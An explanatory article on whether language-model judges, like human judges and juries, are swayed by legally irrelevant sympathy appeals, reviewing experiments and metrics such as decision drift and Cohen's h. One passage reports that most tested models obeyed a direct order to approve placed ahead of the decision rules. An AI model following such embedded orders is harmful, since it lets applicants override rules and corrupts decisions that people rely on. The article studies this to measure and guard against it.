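# Do language model judges respond to irrelevant sympathy appeals as human adjudicators do?

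## What is an irrelevant sympathy appeal, and how is its effect measured?

A model judge is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores, ranks, screens or decides on material submitted by people or other models. A sympathy appeal is content in that material that invites pity or leniency towards the person being judged, such as a student's account of a terrible month, a borrower's fear of losing the house or a defendant's remorse. Often the rule for the decision gives such content no weight, which makes it irrelevant. Psychologists and legal scholars have long studied whether it sways judges and juries anyway, and researchers have more recently begun testing language models in similar ways.

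### Model judges and their current uses

In AI research, "LLM-as-a-judge" usually means a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, defines it as a model prompted with criteria or a rubric to apply to another model's output, and lists lower cost and greater speed as its advantages over human grading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common forms of grading: the model scores a single answer, picks the better of two answers, or scores an answer against a reference answer.

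Exam scripts and loan applications differ from model output because a person usually wrote them and has something to lose. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes models that evaluate other models' output from models that label text no model wrote. Sympathy appeals matter most in text written by people, and institutions have begun to use models on it.

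Grading is the most familiar case. Anthropic (2025) analysed about 74,000 conversations that higher-education staff held with its Claude models in May and June 2025. Grading was less common than other uses, but when teachers did grade with Claude, 48.9% of that use was heavily automated (quoted in Kelly, 2025, *Top 3 Faculty Uses of Gen AI*). The teachers Anthropic surveyed thought AI was least effective at grading. In England, AI cannot legally be the sole means of determining a student's mark for a formal qualification, according to the exams regulator, Ofqual (2026).

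Universities also use language models to screen applicants. For the admissions cycle that opened in August 2025, Virginia Tech (2025) replaced one of the two human readers of each application essay with a language model. The human and the model both score the essay on a 12-point scale, and if their scores differ by more than two points, a second human reads it. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), the model's role is to confirm the human score, and admissions staff make every final decision. A sympathy appeal that shifted both scores equally would therefore not trigger the extra reading.

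The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit that provides private alternatives to court, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. According to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association trained the system on its own past construction awards, and parties must opt in. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, records that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026. The association has since opened it to commercial disputes. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the model summarises both sides' submissions, analyses the key issues and drafts a proposed award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties can correct the summaries, but they never see the draft award or the analysis behind it.

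Some AI tools in courtrooms assist human judges rather than act as model judges. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran a trial with 1,559 Pakistani judges, some of whom received an assistant called JudgeGPT. Those judges used it mainly for legal research and drafting, and still decided the cases themselves. The line between an assistant and a model judge is not sharp, though, because a person also makes the final decision at Virginia Tech and in arbitration. A sympathy appeal that influenced the model's output there would affect the outcome only through a score or draft that the person then reads.

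### Relevance depends on the rule

Content is decision-irrelevant when it should not affect the outcome under the rule that governs the decision, so whether a story is irrelevant depends on the rule. For example, if a lender's only test is a minimum credit score, an applicant's three-month illness should make no difference. If the lender also has a hardship waiver for borrowers who lost income through illness, the illness may decide the outcome, and a model that ignored it would be making a mistake.

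The most detailed examples are in *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026), which tested eight language models on invented cases of lending, university grade appeals and emergency triage. In the grade cases, a student who appeals more than 24 hours after a deadline needs outside verification, such as a medical note, dated within two business days of that deadline. Illness therefore counts only with proof, and a moving personal account is not enough. In the triage cases, the nurse must disregard a patient's description of distress but act at once on a blood oxygen level below 92%.

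When Chun and Elkins later added immigration cases, they left out rules with many waivers, because a hardship story could be a legal ground for an exception under those rules. This keeps legally relevant hardship out of the experiment, but it also limits the test to decisions where sympathy is easiest to rule out, which leaves out much of immigration law.

Even under a fixed rule, a story meant to win pity can contain information relevant to the decision. Chun and Elkins point out that an account of hardship may suggest financial instability, which bears on lending. A lender with some discretion might reasonably count that against the applicant. Approvals could then fall after a sad story for reasons other than a lack of pity, so an experiment meant to isolate the effect of sympathy has to keep such hints out of the text.

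Pity is only one way a borrower might try to win approval. "Please make an exception, I am desperate" is a sympathy appeal. "The credit bureau has corrected my score to 700" is evidence, because if true it changes the right answer, and a careful lender would check it. "Your regional manager has already agreed to this" is a claim of authority. "Approve this application regardless of the rules" is an instruction to the model, and if it works, that is because language models are built to follow instructions. If a single letter contains all of these and an approval follows, nobody can tell which sentence was responsible.

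Chun and Elkins therefore tested hardship stories and direct orders separately. They had another model write three types of stronger text: one that made the emotional appeal as strong as possible, one that hinted at evidence, and one that relied on authority and social pressure. In a separate experiment, they placed a direct order to approve ahead of the rules. Seven of the eight models largely obeyed the order, while the hardship stories hardly changed the overall approval rate.

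### The loan case

One of Chun and Elkins's lending cases shows how the measurement works. A homeowner applies to refinance a mortgage. The lender requires a FICO score, a standard American credit score, of at least 680, debt payments of no more than 40% of income, and a stated income within 5% of the figure in the tax documents. The applicant's debt ratio is 38.5% and the income meets the requirement, but the credit score is 672, so the correct decision is to deny the application.

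The researchers then add a vivid story of insecure housing and personal danger to one version of the file. In another, they add a neutral passage, for instance about a botanical garden, that is within 10% of the story's length. Neither passage changes the credit score, so both versions should end in denial. In a further version, they change the score to 700, which should switch the decision to approval.

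The botanical garden text controls for length, because a longer prompt may change a model's output whatever the extra words are about. Comparing the story with the bare file would therefore mix the effect of pity with the effect of length. A truly neutral text is hard to find. In one of the samples that Chun and Elkins print, the writer politely thanks the office for its time and asks for a decision strictly under the rules, which is itself a small appeal to strictness. Any effect this had would probably widen the gap between the two versions rather than hide one.

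Decision drift is the size of that gap:

decision drift = favourable-decision rate with the sympathy appeal − favourable-decision rate with the neutral text

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same file can produce different decisions on different runs. Chun and Elkins ran each version 20 times per model. Suppose a model approves the 672 applicant in 3 of 20 runs with the hardship story and in 1 of 20 with the neutral passage. The approval rates are 15% and 5%, so the drift is +10 percentage points. A model that applies the rule perfectly has a drift of zero.

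But a drift of zero does not show that the story had no effect. Imagine 100 matched pairs, each made up of one decision with the story and one with the neutral text, in which the story turns ten denials into approvals and ten approvals into denials. The approval rate is unchanged, yet 20 decisions are different. The flip rate picks this up:

flip rate = matched pairs in which the two decisions differ ÷ all matched pairs

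Here it is 20%. In Chun and Elkins's main experiment, 194 of 6,734 pairs (2.9%) flipped. Of these, 88 flipped towards the favourable decision and 106 away from it, for a net change of 18 pairs, or about 0.3 percentage points, against the applicants.

Some flips happen by chance. If a model approves with probability p whichever text is in the file, two independent runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and about 2% when p is 0.01. Chun and Elkins attribute their flips to this leftover randomness. The near-even split fits that explanation, but it would also fit a set of stories that helped some applicants and harmed others. Comparing two runs of the same neutral text would separate the two explanations, because it measures the flip rate from chance alone, and any excess in the story condition can then be attributed to the story.

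Opposite changes can also cancel out across cases. Chun and Elkins include a second homeowner, with a score of 695 and a debt ratio of 32.1%, who meets every criterion. Suppose emotional text made a model careless, so that it wrongly approved the 672 applicant 10 percentage points more often and wrongly denied the 695 applicant 10 percentage points more often. Average drift across the two cases would be zero, even though the model made more errors in both. Studies therefore need to report drift for each case as well as overall. They also need to include some applicants who deserve approval, because the approval rate cannot fall for an applicant whom the model always denies under the neutral text.

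The version with a score of 700 is a positive control, a test condition in which a relevant fact changes, to show that the decision-maker can change its decision when it should. Without this check, a model that denied every application would seem impartial, because its drift and flip rate would both be zero. The models in Chun and Elkins's study passed such checks 82.2% of the time, with the failures concentrated in two grade appeals that depended on what counts as adequate documentation. If a model often fails to respond to relevant changes in the evidence, an unchanged decision after a sad story is weaker evidence that it is following the rule.

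Chun and Elkins calculate that 20 runs per version would reliably detect only drifts of about 44 points or more. Pooling 14,618 responses across models and cases lowers this threshold to 2.2 points, but has the drawback of the averaging just described. They treat any drift within 3 points in either direction as practically zero. For a lender with 10,000 applications a year, a 3-point drift could change 300 decisions, so whether that margin is tight enough depends largely on who is using it.

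### Comparing studies with Cohen's h

Percentage points are awkward for comparing one study with another, because the same ten points can mean different things. A rise from 50% to 60% is modest. A rise from 5% to 15% triples the number of approvals. Experiments on jurors and tests of model judges often start from very different base rates, and researchers therefore convert the two rates into a common measure, Cohen's h:

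h = 2·arcsin(√p1) − 2·arcsin(√p2)

Here p1 is the favourable-decision rate with the sympathy appeal and p2 is the rate with the neutral text. Both are proportions between 0 and 1, and the angles are in radians. The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a change of a given number of percentage points is larger relative to the random variation in the data. The *es.h* manual page in the powertools documentation credits the measure to Jacob Cohen's *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, whose second edition appeared in 1988.

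If a hypothetical lender approves 60% of borderline applicants who tell a hardship story and 50% of those who do not, the drift is ten points. Twice the arcsine of √0.6 is about 1.772 and twice the arcsine of √0.5 is about 1.571, so h, the difference between them, is about 0.20. The earlier model, with rates of 15% and 5%, had the same drift, but its h is about 0.34. Real Statistics' *Cohen's h Effect Size* gives 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, as a rough guide when nothing better is available.

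Opposite flips cancel in h, as they do in drift, because both use the same two rates. Using h to compare two experiments also doesn't make the experiments alike. Chun and Elkins compare their models' h of 0.003 with a human range of 0.3 to 0.8, which they take from research on framing (how the wording of a choice affects it) and on jurors who hear evidence that a judge then tells them to ignore. Those weaknesses are related to being swayed by sympathy, but the people in that research were not deciding on the 672 applicant, and most of them were not responding to a plea for pity.

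## Do professional judges rule differently for parties they pity?

Judges are a good group for studying the effects of pity because their role requires them to set it aside. American federal judges swear to administer justice "without respect to persons", and most judges say they can do so. At her Senate confirmation hearing in 2010, Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, described judging as "law all the way down". Her description is close to formalism, the view that judges decide cases by applying legal rules to the facts. For about a century, legal realists have countered that other considerations also shape decisions, including a judge's feelings about the people in the case.

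*Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) tested the realist view on more than 1,800 judges, most of them from American trial courts. Between 2008 and 2013, the researchers spoke at 18 training sessions for judges. Before each talk, the judges filled in an anonymous questionnaire with three to five short hypothetical cases. The talks had vague titles such as "judicial decision making", so the judges did not know what the researchers were studying.

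Each case had at least two versions, which raised the same legal question about different people or circumstances. The researchers gave each judge one version at random. If the groups' rulings differed by more than chance would explain, a difference in the wording must have caused it.

### The forged visa and the late affidavit

In the largest experiment, 508 judges had to decide whether a Peruvian man had forged an identification document by pasting a forged American entry visa into his genuine passport. No court had settled this question. In the Ohio version, the man would be deported either way, but he could first spend up to 180 days in prison if the judge found forgery instead of dismissing the case.

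Half the judges read that the man had come to earn money for his critically ill nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. The other half read that he had come to track down someone who had stolen money from a drug cartel. The researchers call this second version "killer", although the printed case includes no plan to kill anyone. Of the judges who read about the daughter, 44% found forgery, compared with 60% of the others. If the story made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. Cohen's h is 0.33, between the conventional thresholds for a small and a medium effect.

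A defendant's reason for entering the country is not part of the offence, so it should not have affected the ruling on forgery. It can properly affect the sentence, which the federal trial judges in the sample were also asked to choose. They gave the father shorter sentences on average, whichever way they ruled on forgery. Judges who found no forgery gave him an average of 2.9 months and the cartel's man 5.3, while those who found forgery gave them 5.2 and 7.9 months respectively.

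These judges could therefore act on their sympathy lawfully, but Wistrich and colleagues conclude that it still affected how they read the statute. Consistent with this, 19 of 39 federal judges found forgery in the father's case, compared with 36 of 57 in the case of the cartel's man. But with so few judges, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the evidence for this effect is weaker in this group than in the overall result.

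The gap between the two men was similar among experienced and newly appointed judges, although the new appointees were harsher on both. The gap was somewhat wider among female judges (22 points) than among male judges (14 points), but this difference did not recur in the other cases.

In the second experiment, 138 judges in New York and Canada considered a different question of interpretation. An imaginary law protected a marijuana user if a doctor "has stated" under oath that the drug would probably help with a serious or debilitating condition. The defendant obtained his doctor's statement only after police had caught him with marijuana and arrested him. The judges had to decide whether the statement came too late to protect him.

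For one group of judges, the defendant was a married 55-year-old accountant with no criminal record who was dying of bone cancer. For the other, he was an unemployed 19-year-old with mild seizures who was on probation for beating his former girlfriend. The judges dismissed the charge against the dying man 84% of the time and against the young man 54% of the time, an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.67.

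The overall figure averages over large differences between groups of judges. Judges of New York City's criminal court dismissed the charge for 81% of the older defendants and 38% of the younger ones. Among Canadian judges who did not specialise in criminal trials, the figures were 100% and 65%. Among those who did, they were almost the same, at 76% and 74% (h = 0.06).

Only 36 Canadian specialists answered, so their 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 28 points either way. These judges may have been impartial, or they may have had a substantial bias that so small a group could not reveal. Their result is also weak evidence that specialists resist sympathy, because the New York judges also specialised in criminal cases and showed a wide gap.

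A judge might also have doubted the young man's defence for a reason unrelated to pity. The law covered serious or debilitating conditions, and his doctor said that his illness was not debilitating. But the doctor also stated that the young man qualified, and the questionnaire asked only about the timing of the statement.

### The strip search and the other people arrested

A third case, given to 231 Minnesota judges, concerned a city that strip-searched everyone entering the general population of its jail. The plaintiff argued that the policy was unconstitutional on its face, meaning in every situation where the city might apply it. The leading Supreme Court precedent told courts to defer to prison officials on security, and federal appeals courts disagreed about whether it allowed such blanket searches. (The Supreme Court approved them in 2012, after the experiment.)

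The plaintiff was either a 19-year-old student arrested for trespassing at a protest against tuition fees, or a 34-year-old man with a violent record arrested after attacking a shop clerk with a razor blade. In both versions, officers searched the plaintiff by force in a hallway and then left the plaintiff naked in a cold room for two hours. Of the judges, 84% ruled for the student and 50% ruled for the man with the violent record. The effect size (Cohen's h = 0.74) is the largest of the main comparisons.

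Wistrich and colleagues described the same two plaintiffs to other judges, but said each was suing on behalf of a class of people. The student's success rate fell to 65%, while the robber's stayed almost the same, at 51%. The gap shrank from 34 points to 14, and h fell to 0.29.

The researchers suspect that the words "class representative" made judges think of everyone else the ruling would cover. The robber resembled the arrestees they imagined, so thinking of the others made no difference to him. The student was unusually vulnerable, and her advantage shrank once the judges had more typical arrestees in mind. Legally, the words should not have mattered, because a challenge to the policy in all its applications already concerned everyone the city might search.

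This explanation is plausible but tentative. The researchers found the pattern puzzling and offered the explanation only after seeing the results, and the evidence that the class action changed the gap fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The plaintiffs also differed in sex, age, criminal record and alleged offence, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences gave the student her advantage.

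In an earlier pilot of the same case, judges ruled for the less sympathetic plaintiff more often. The researchers asked 60 Ohio appeal judges to review a lower court's ruling that the policy was unconstitutional. The plaintiff was either the robber or a Catholic nun arrested at an antiwar protest. Of the judges who read about the robber, 63% upheld the ruling in his favour, compared with 48% of those who read about the nun. The difference (h = −0.29) was about as large as the student's advantage in the class action, but with 53 answers it was well within the range of chance (p = 0.41).

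Wistrich and colleagues report the pilot in a footnote and suggest that the politics of antiwar protest may have affected it. That may be right, but the student had also been arrested at a protest. The pilot is too small to overturn the main result, but it suggests that judges may not treat a party better just because researchers find that party sympathetic.

### Debt, drugs and pollution

The bankruptcy experiment tested 201 bankruptcy judges, about 57% of those then sitting in the United States, on a decision they make all the time. In the case, a debtor had spent $3,276 on a new credit card during a trip to Florida and later filed for bankruptcy. The bank argued that the debtor had never expected to repay the money, which would make the debt fraudulent and prevent the judge from cancelling it.

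In one version, the debtor had spent the money on a spring-break holiday, including rounds of drinks for friends. In the other, the debtor had spent it on visiting their mother, who had cancer, and buying her medicine. Judges cancelled the debt in 32% of the holiday cases and 52% of the sick-mother cases (effect size h = 0.42). Whether the debtor was called Janice or Jared made no significant difference.

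The purpose of the trip was arguably relevant. Fraud depends on what the debtor knew and intended, and a judge might reasonably infer that someone who looks after a sick parent is less likely to run up a debt in bad faith. Wistrich and colleagues accept this point but consider it a weakness of this case only.

The narcotics case concerned a janitor at a ferry terminal who had failed a random drug test. The test was lawful only if his job was sensitive for safety. Otherwise, the judge had to exclude both the test result and the drugs found in a search of his locker. The type of drug had no bearing on whether his job was sensitive for safety, but judges excluded the evidence 56% of the time when the drugs were marijuana and 45% of the time when they were heroin. The difference (h = 0.21) missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.08).

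This experiment's result is harder to interpret for two reasons. First, the researchers changed the case between groups. It initially involved $4,000 worth of heroin, which made no difference to the rulings of a group of New York administrative judges. For the other groups, the researchers raised the amount to $15,000 and added a list of contacts at a high school. The difference among those groups was significant (p = 0.04), but that calculation leaves out the first group. Second, 71 of the 366 judges gave no usable answer, nearly all of them at one session in Connecticut.

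In the final experiment, 391 state judges decided how much a businessman should pay in punitive damages for dumping toxic waste in a lake and poisoning the lake's owner. The median award was $1 million when the polluter lived in the judge's own state and $1.5 million when he lived in another. The averages were closer, at $1.98 million and $2.15 million. In Ohio the two medians were the same. The overall difference was significant on one statistical test and narrowly missed significance on another. This case measures loyalty to one's own group, so it adds little to the evidence on pity.

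The table shows how often judges ruled for each party in the other five cases and the pilot, with h calculated from the published counts.

| Ruling | More appealing version | Less appealing version | Gap in points | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | Father, 56% | Cartel's man, 40% | +16 | 0.33 |
| Marijuana charge dismissed, all judges | Dying man, 84% | Young man, 54% | +30 | 0.67 |
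| Marijuana charge dismissed, Canadian criminal specialists | Dying man, 76% | Young man, 74% | +3 | 0.06 |
| Strip-search policy struck down, individual claim | Student, 84% | Robber, 50% | +34 | 0.74 |
| Strip-search policy struck down, class action | Student, 65% | Robber, 51% | +14 | 0.29 |
| Ruling against strip-search policy upheld, pilot | Nun, 48% | Robber, 63% | −14 | −0.29 |
| Debt cancelled | Carer, 52% | Holidaymaker, 32% | +20 | 0.42 |
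| Drug evidence excluded | Marijuana, 56% | Heroin, 45% | +11 | 0.21 |

### Close questions and extreme parties

None of these gaps is a decision drift in the sense used earlier, because no version had a neutral party. Suppose the judges had read about a Peruvian man who simply wanted a better job. If 60% had found forgery, the same as for the cartel's man, the whole gap would reflect pity for the father. If 44% had, the same as for the father, it would reflect hostility towards the cartel. The strip-search case weakly suggests that pity played a part, because the class action lowered the student's success rate and left the robber's unchanged. In the narcotics case, hostility towards the heroin dealer was probably stronger than pity for the marijuana smoker.

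The study can't give a flip rate either, because no judge saw both versions of a case. Some judges may have ignored the parties completely, while others reacted strongly and a few may have reacted in the opposite direction. Wistrich and colleagues did not ask the judges how they felt about the parties, so the role of sympathy is an inference from the kinds of people described in the cases.

The researchers also chose legal questions that were close or governed by vague tests. They expect few judges would defy a clear rule to help a sympathetic party, and they say their findings support a "tame" version of realism, in which feelings matter when the law leaves room for them. In Chun and Elkins's study, by contrast, the lender's rule gives a definite answer for the mortgage applicant with a credit score of 672.
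Refusing that applicant despite a sad story is therefore an easier test for a model than the one these judges faced.

Most disputes that reach a court are not this close. Wistrich and colleagues quote the judge Benjamin Cardozo, who thought the law settles at least nine-tenths of cases in advance. But close cases can matter out of proportion to their number, because courts use them to decide what a law means. If a likeable plaintiff brings the first case under a new statute, the court may read the statute broadly, and later plaintiffs will benefit whether they are likeable or not. An unlikeable first plaintiff could have the opposite effect. The danger is greatest in appeal courts, since trial courts do not bind one another.

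The hypothetical format could bias the results in either direction. The judges knew that nobody would go to prison and that no higher court would review their answers, which may have made them less careful. A one-page description also arouses less feeling than a frightened person in the courtroom. And the judges had to make a choice that they can often avoid in real cases. In a real trial, a judge could convict the dying man and suspend his sentence, showing mercy without stretching the statute.

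These cases also contain sympathetic facts, but nobody in them begs the judge for leniency or expresses remorse. Judges hear such appeals constantly and may discount them. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017), a survey of the research, reports that judges largely ignored apologies in one set of studies covering civil and criminal cases. Someone's circumstances may therefore influence a judge even when an explicit request for pity does not.

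### Liking and emotion

Terry Maroney, a law professor who studies judges' emotions, accepts much of the evidence but disputes what it measures. In her reply, *Why Choose?* (2015), she argues that the experiments test the "affect heuristic", in which a quick feeling of liking or disliking replaces a harder judgement. A short questionnaire about a devoted father or a cartel's enforcer is well suited to producing that reaction. She finds the forgery, marijuana and drug-test cases the most convincing and sets aside the debt and pollution cases, where the details that varied might have been relevant.

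Maroney's concept of emotion is broader than liking. Emotion can build slowly and involve complicated judgements, and people can examine and regulate it. She imagines a judge sentencing a drug addict who wants to recover and whose children will go into foster care if he is imprisoned. His victim is an elderly widow who lost her home to his fraud. The judge may feel compassion for both, along with anger and worry about the public reaction, and a simple scale from like to dislike can't capture this mix. Maroney would begin studying such feelings with interviews and courtroom observation. She also notes that researchers who wanted to test emotion directly could have induced it in the judges.

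Maroney also objects to the contrast between law and feelings in the paper's title. The researchers deliberately chose legal questions with no settled answer, so a judge who ruled for the father was choosing between two defensible readings of the law, and feelings may have helped the judge choose. She thinks some areas of law, such as sentencing, properly leave room for emotion.

Her criticism narrows the conclusion but does not overturn it. The purpose of the man's journey had no bearing on whether he had forged a document, yet it changed how judges answered. It is less certain that they pitied the father rather than approved of him. The experiments also do not show what a judge would do after thinking about the case for an hour, but later researchers have tested judges in conditions closer to that.

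### Experiments with more time

In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They varied the law and how sympathetic the parties were, and found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges' decisions. They had registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a favourable analysis later.

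The dispute depended on which state's law applied. Some judges had to follow a firm rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to follow a looser standard, which selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. If vague law leaves more room for feelings, sympathy should have had more influence under the standard. Summarising their results in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report no bias towards the more sympathetic party under either the rule or the standard, although judges under both leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs.

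This study is the most direct challenge to the 2015 results, but it is small. If the judges were split evenly, about 30 saw each version of the parties. When a decision has two possible outcomes, groups of that size can reliably detect only a gap of about 36 percentage points or more, which is wider than any of the main gaps in the 2015 experiments. The judges also did not apply the law mechanically. Klerman and Spamann report in a 2021 working paper on the same experiment that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it.

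Other long experiments did find that the defendant mattered. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reported a large effect of this kind in a war-crimes appeal. In *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), 299 judges from seven countries had up to 55 minutes to decide an international criminal appeal and set a prison sentence. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, which the researchers estimated was smaller than the effect of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

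So more time and fuller materials do not reliably remove the influence of irrelevant characteristics. The subject of the case may matter more, since judges have less reason to feel strongly about an ordinary road accident than about a serious crime.

### Evidence from real rulings

Court records show how judges decide when the consequences are real, but researchers usually cannot control which defendants have a sad story. They have to compare sympathetic and unsympathetic cases that may also differ in other ways. Rachlinski and Wistrich illustrate the problem with a well-known study, which found that Israeli parole judges granted far more requests just after a meal break than towards the end of a session. Later researchers pointed out that prisoners with lawyers, who succeed about twice as often, tended to come first in each session, so hunger was not the only possible explanation.

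The closest match to one of the 2015 experiments is Segal, Sood and Woodson's *The "Murder Scene Exception"—Myth or Reality?* (2019), a study of real disputes over police searches in the federal appeals courts. Judges were less likely to exclude evidence when the crime was more serious, as measured by the penalty set by law. The intrusiveness of the search, which is legally relevant, had a separate effect. This supports the weak narcotics result with evidence from actual cases. Both results are ambiguous, however, because a judge may be thinking about the danger of releasing a serious offender without particularly disliking the person.

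Studies of physical attractiveness come closer to testing the effect of personal liking. In courtroom observations described by Rachlinski and Wistrich, attractive defendants received shorter sentences than unattractive ones but were found guilty just as often. In another study, attractive defendants received lower bail for minor offences and the same bail for serious ones. These findings suggest that appearance matters most where the judge has discretion and the stakes are low. But a British study found that magistrates convicted attractive defendants less often, and the few experiments on judges have found that looks had no effect.

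Hostility towards a group can also show up in case outcomes. Until the mid-1990s, Muslims who brought religious-freedom claims in American courts succeeded about as often as other claimants. Their success rate then fell sharply as the public came to associate Muslims with terrorism, while the rate for other claimants held steady. This pattern fits the realist view that feelings about a party can influence a ruling.

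Rachlinski and Wistrich warn that researchers tend to look for judges' failings, and that no study gives a usable estimate of how many cases politics, prejudice or other errors distort. Chen and Philippe (2023) later measured one narrow influence precisely. In *Clash of norms judicial leniency on defendant birthdays*, they examined 4.8 million decisions to see whether judges are more lenient when a case falls on the defendant's birthday. A birthday is legally irrelevant, and defendants sentenced the day before or after theirs make a natural comparison group, much like the neutral text in an experiment.

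French courts imposed 1% fewer sentences on defendants' birthdays, and the sentences were around 5% shorter. American federal judges rounded sentences down on birthdays, except where rounding up would make the defendant eligible for a reduction for good behaviour. The leniency did not appear on the days just before or after. A 5% reduction takes about 18 days off a one-year sentence. That is a much smaller effect than most of the gaps in the 2015 experiments, but a birthday is also a much weaker reason for sympathy than a dying child.

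## Do juries respond to pity and remorse?

Lawyers and judges accept some sympathy from a jury that they would criticise in a judge. In *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that states must offer a jury trial for serious crimes, partly because a defendant might prefer a jury to the "perhaps less sympathetic reaction of the single judge". The Court relied on Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study *The American Jury* (1966). *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) counts more than 200 American court decisions that cite the study.

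### What judges reported about their juries

Kalven and Zeisel mailed questionnaires to 3,500 trial judges, and about 550 sent back reports on roughly 3,500 criminal trials. For each trial, the judge recorded the jury's verdict and the verdict he would have given without a jury. When the two differed, the judge also explained why he thought the jury had disagreed.

*Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reports that judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials, while the jury was more lenient in 19% and harsher in 3%. Kalven and Zeisel then sorted and weighted the judges' explanations for the disagreements. They attributed 54% of the disagreement to different readings of the evidence and 40% to jurors' feelings about the law or the defendant. The remaining 6% came from unequal lawyers and from facts that only the judge knew.

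The best-known figure covers only criminal cases in which judge and jury disagreed. Wistrich and colleagues cite Kalven and Zeisel as finding that jurors' sympathies accounted for roughly 20% of those disagreements. Linder's *Juror Empathy and Race* gives 22%, in loose wording that could be read as a share of all trials. That reading can't be right, because judge and jury disagreed in only about 22% of trials for all reasons combined. A fifth of those disagreements is four or five trials in every hundred. Linder adds that sympathy played some part in about twice as many cases.

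The judges' comments illustrate what they meant by sympathy. One defendant, disabled by polio, came to court on crutches and cried on the witness stand. In another trial, four jurors cried along with the defendant's wife. A third jury acquitted a man accused of tax evasion who had lost his home, his son and a leg during the years in question. The judge described the acquittal as a use of "the power of pardon". The hardship may have been partly relevant, though, since a man in such trouble might have failed to pay without meaning to cheat.

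In cases where the judge would have convicted, juries were about four times as likely to acquit defendants the judge called sympathetic as those he called unattractive. According to Linder, the defendants who benefited were most often women, white people, the young and the old.

### Sympathy or doubt?

All these explanations came from judges, who were guessing at what the jurors had thought. In a review of the book, Goldstein (1967) objected that judges may have assumed jurors felt what they expected jurors to feel. A judge who saw the man on crutches win an acquittal might think pity explained it when the jurors had believed his testimony.

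The judge is also a doubtful baseline. His verdict was hypothetical, so he bore no responsibility for it, and the experiments in the previous section suggest that judges respond to likeable parties too. If judge and jury both favoured acquittal out of pity, Kalven and Zeisel would have counted the case as agreement. Their figure therefore estimates how often jurors were more sympathetic than the judge, which is different from decision drift.

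Farrell and Givelber had answers from jurors as well as judges, who filled in separate questionnaires for 289 felony trials held around 2000 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. Juries acquitted against the judge's view in 17% of trials and convicted against it in 6%. The judges' predictions of a conviction were right 86% of the time, but their predictions of an acquittal were right only 69% of the time, which gives some support to Goldstein's doubts.

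The jurors rated their sympathy for the defendant and their worry about what a conviction would do to him, and Farrell and Givelber combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7. The score averaged 2.98 where the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted, and 3.32 where both favoured conviction. The gap remained after they accounted for the evidence, the charge and the court. If pity produced acquittals, the score should have been highest where the jury acquitted against the judge's view.

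This result doesn't show that sympathy harms defendants. Jurors answered after the trial, and, as Farrell and Givelber suggest, those who had just sent someone to prison had more reason to feel sorry for him than those who had let him go. Still, the jurors' accounts don't confirm what the judges told Kalven and Zeisel.

A clean criminal record was more clearly associated with acquittal. Juries acquitted 48% of defendants without a record and 26% of those with one (Cohen's h = 0.48). A clean record may make a defendant more likeable, but it may also make his denial more believable. Two statisticians, Gastwirth and Sinclair, reanalysed Kalven and Zeisel's data and found that judges tended to report jury sympathy when the defendant had no record. Some of what judges reported as sympathy may therefore have been the jury's reaction to the strength of the defence.

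Civil trials give another reason to be cautious about attributing jury leniency to pity. Injured plaintiffs are easy to pity, yet in Kalven and Zeisel's personal injury cases, juries were no more likely than judges to favour them. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports that judge and jury agreed on 79% of those verdicts. Judges may have pitied the plaintiffs just as much. But juries may also be more lenient in criminal trials because they demand stronger proof of guilt than judges do.

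### Similarity and the victim's story

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one detail of a case and hold the rest constant. Most use mock jurors, research participants who read or watch a trial and give a verdict with no real consequences. Devine and colleagues reviewed 206 studies of juries that deliberated, 136 of them with mock juries. They found that demographic similarity between jury and defendant was one of the factors that consistently affected decisions.

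Linder argues that people feel another person's distress more strongly when they share that person's experiences, language or appearance. A juror with a son at college might sympathize with a student charged with possessing marijuana, or even more with the student's parents. A defendant who resembles nobody on the jury therefore benefits less from sympathy.

The evidence on race is less consistent than this account suggests. *Racial bias in mock juror decision-making* (Mitchell, Haw and colleagues, 2005) notes that some experiments find bias against minority defendants and others do not, and that two earlier meta-analyses reached conflicting conclusions. *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition* (Lehmann and Smith) studied real jurors and found that Black jurors leaned towards the defence before deliberating, especially when the defendant was also Black.

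These leanings may not change the verdict. In the trials Farrell and Givelber studied, juries that acquitted when the judge would have convicted were 36% Black on average, compared with 24% for juries that agreed with the judge to convict. But once they accounted for the court and the evidence, neither the jury's racial makeup nor the defendant's race had a significant effect.

Sympathy for a victim can work against the defendant. In many American courts, a victim or bereaved relative may give a victim impact statement describing the harm the crime caused. *The impact of victim impact statements on legal decisions*, a systematic review of 31 experiments and five studies of case files, concluded that it was too early to say whether the statements have a systematic effect. Most of the studies concerned sentencing in American death penalty cases, so they provide little evidence about ordinary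 trials. The harm done may also be legally relevant to sentencing.

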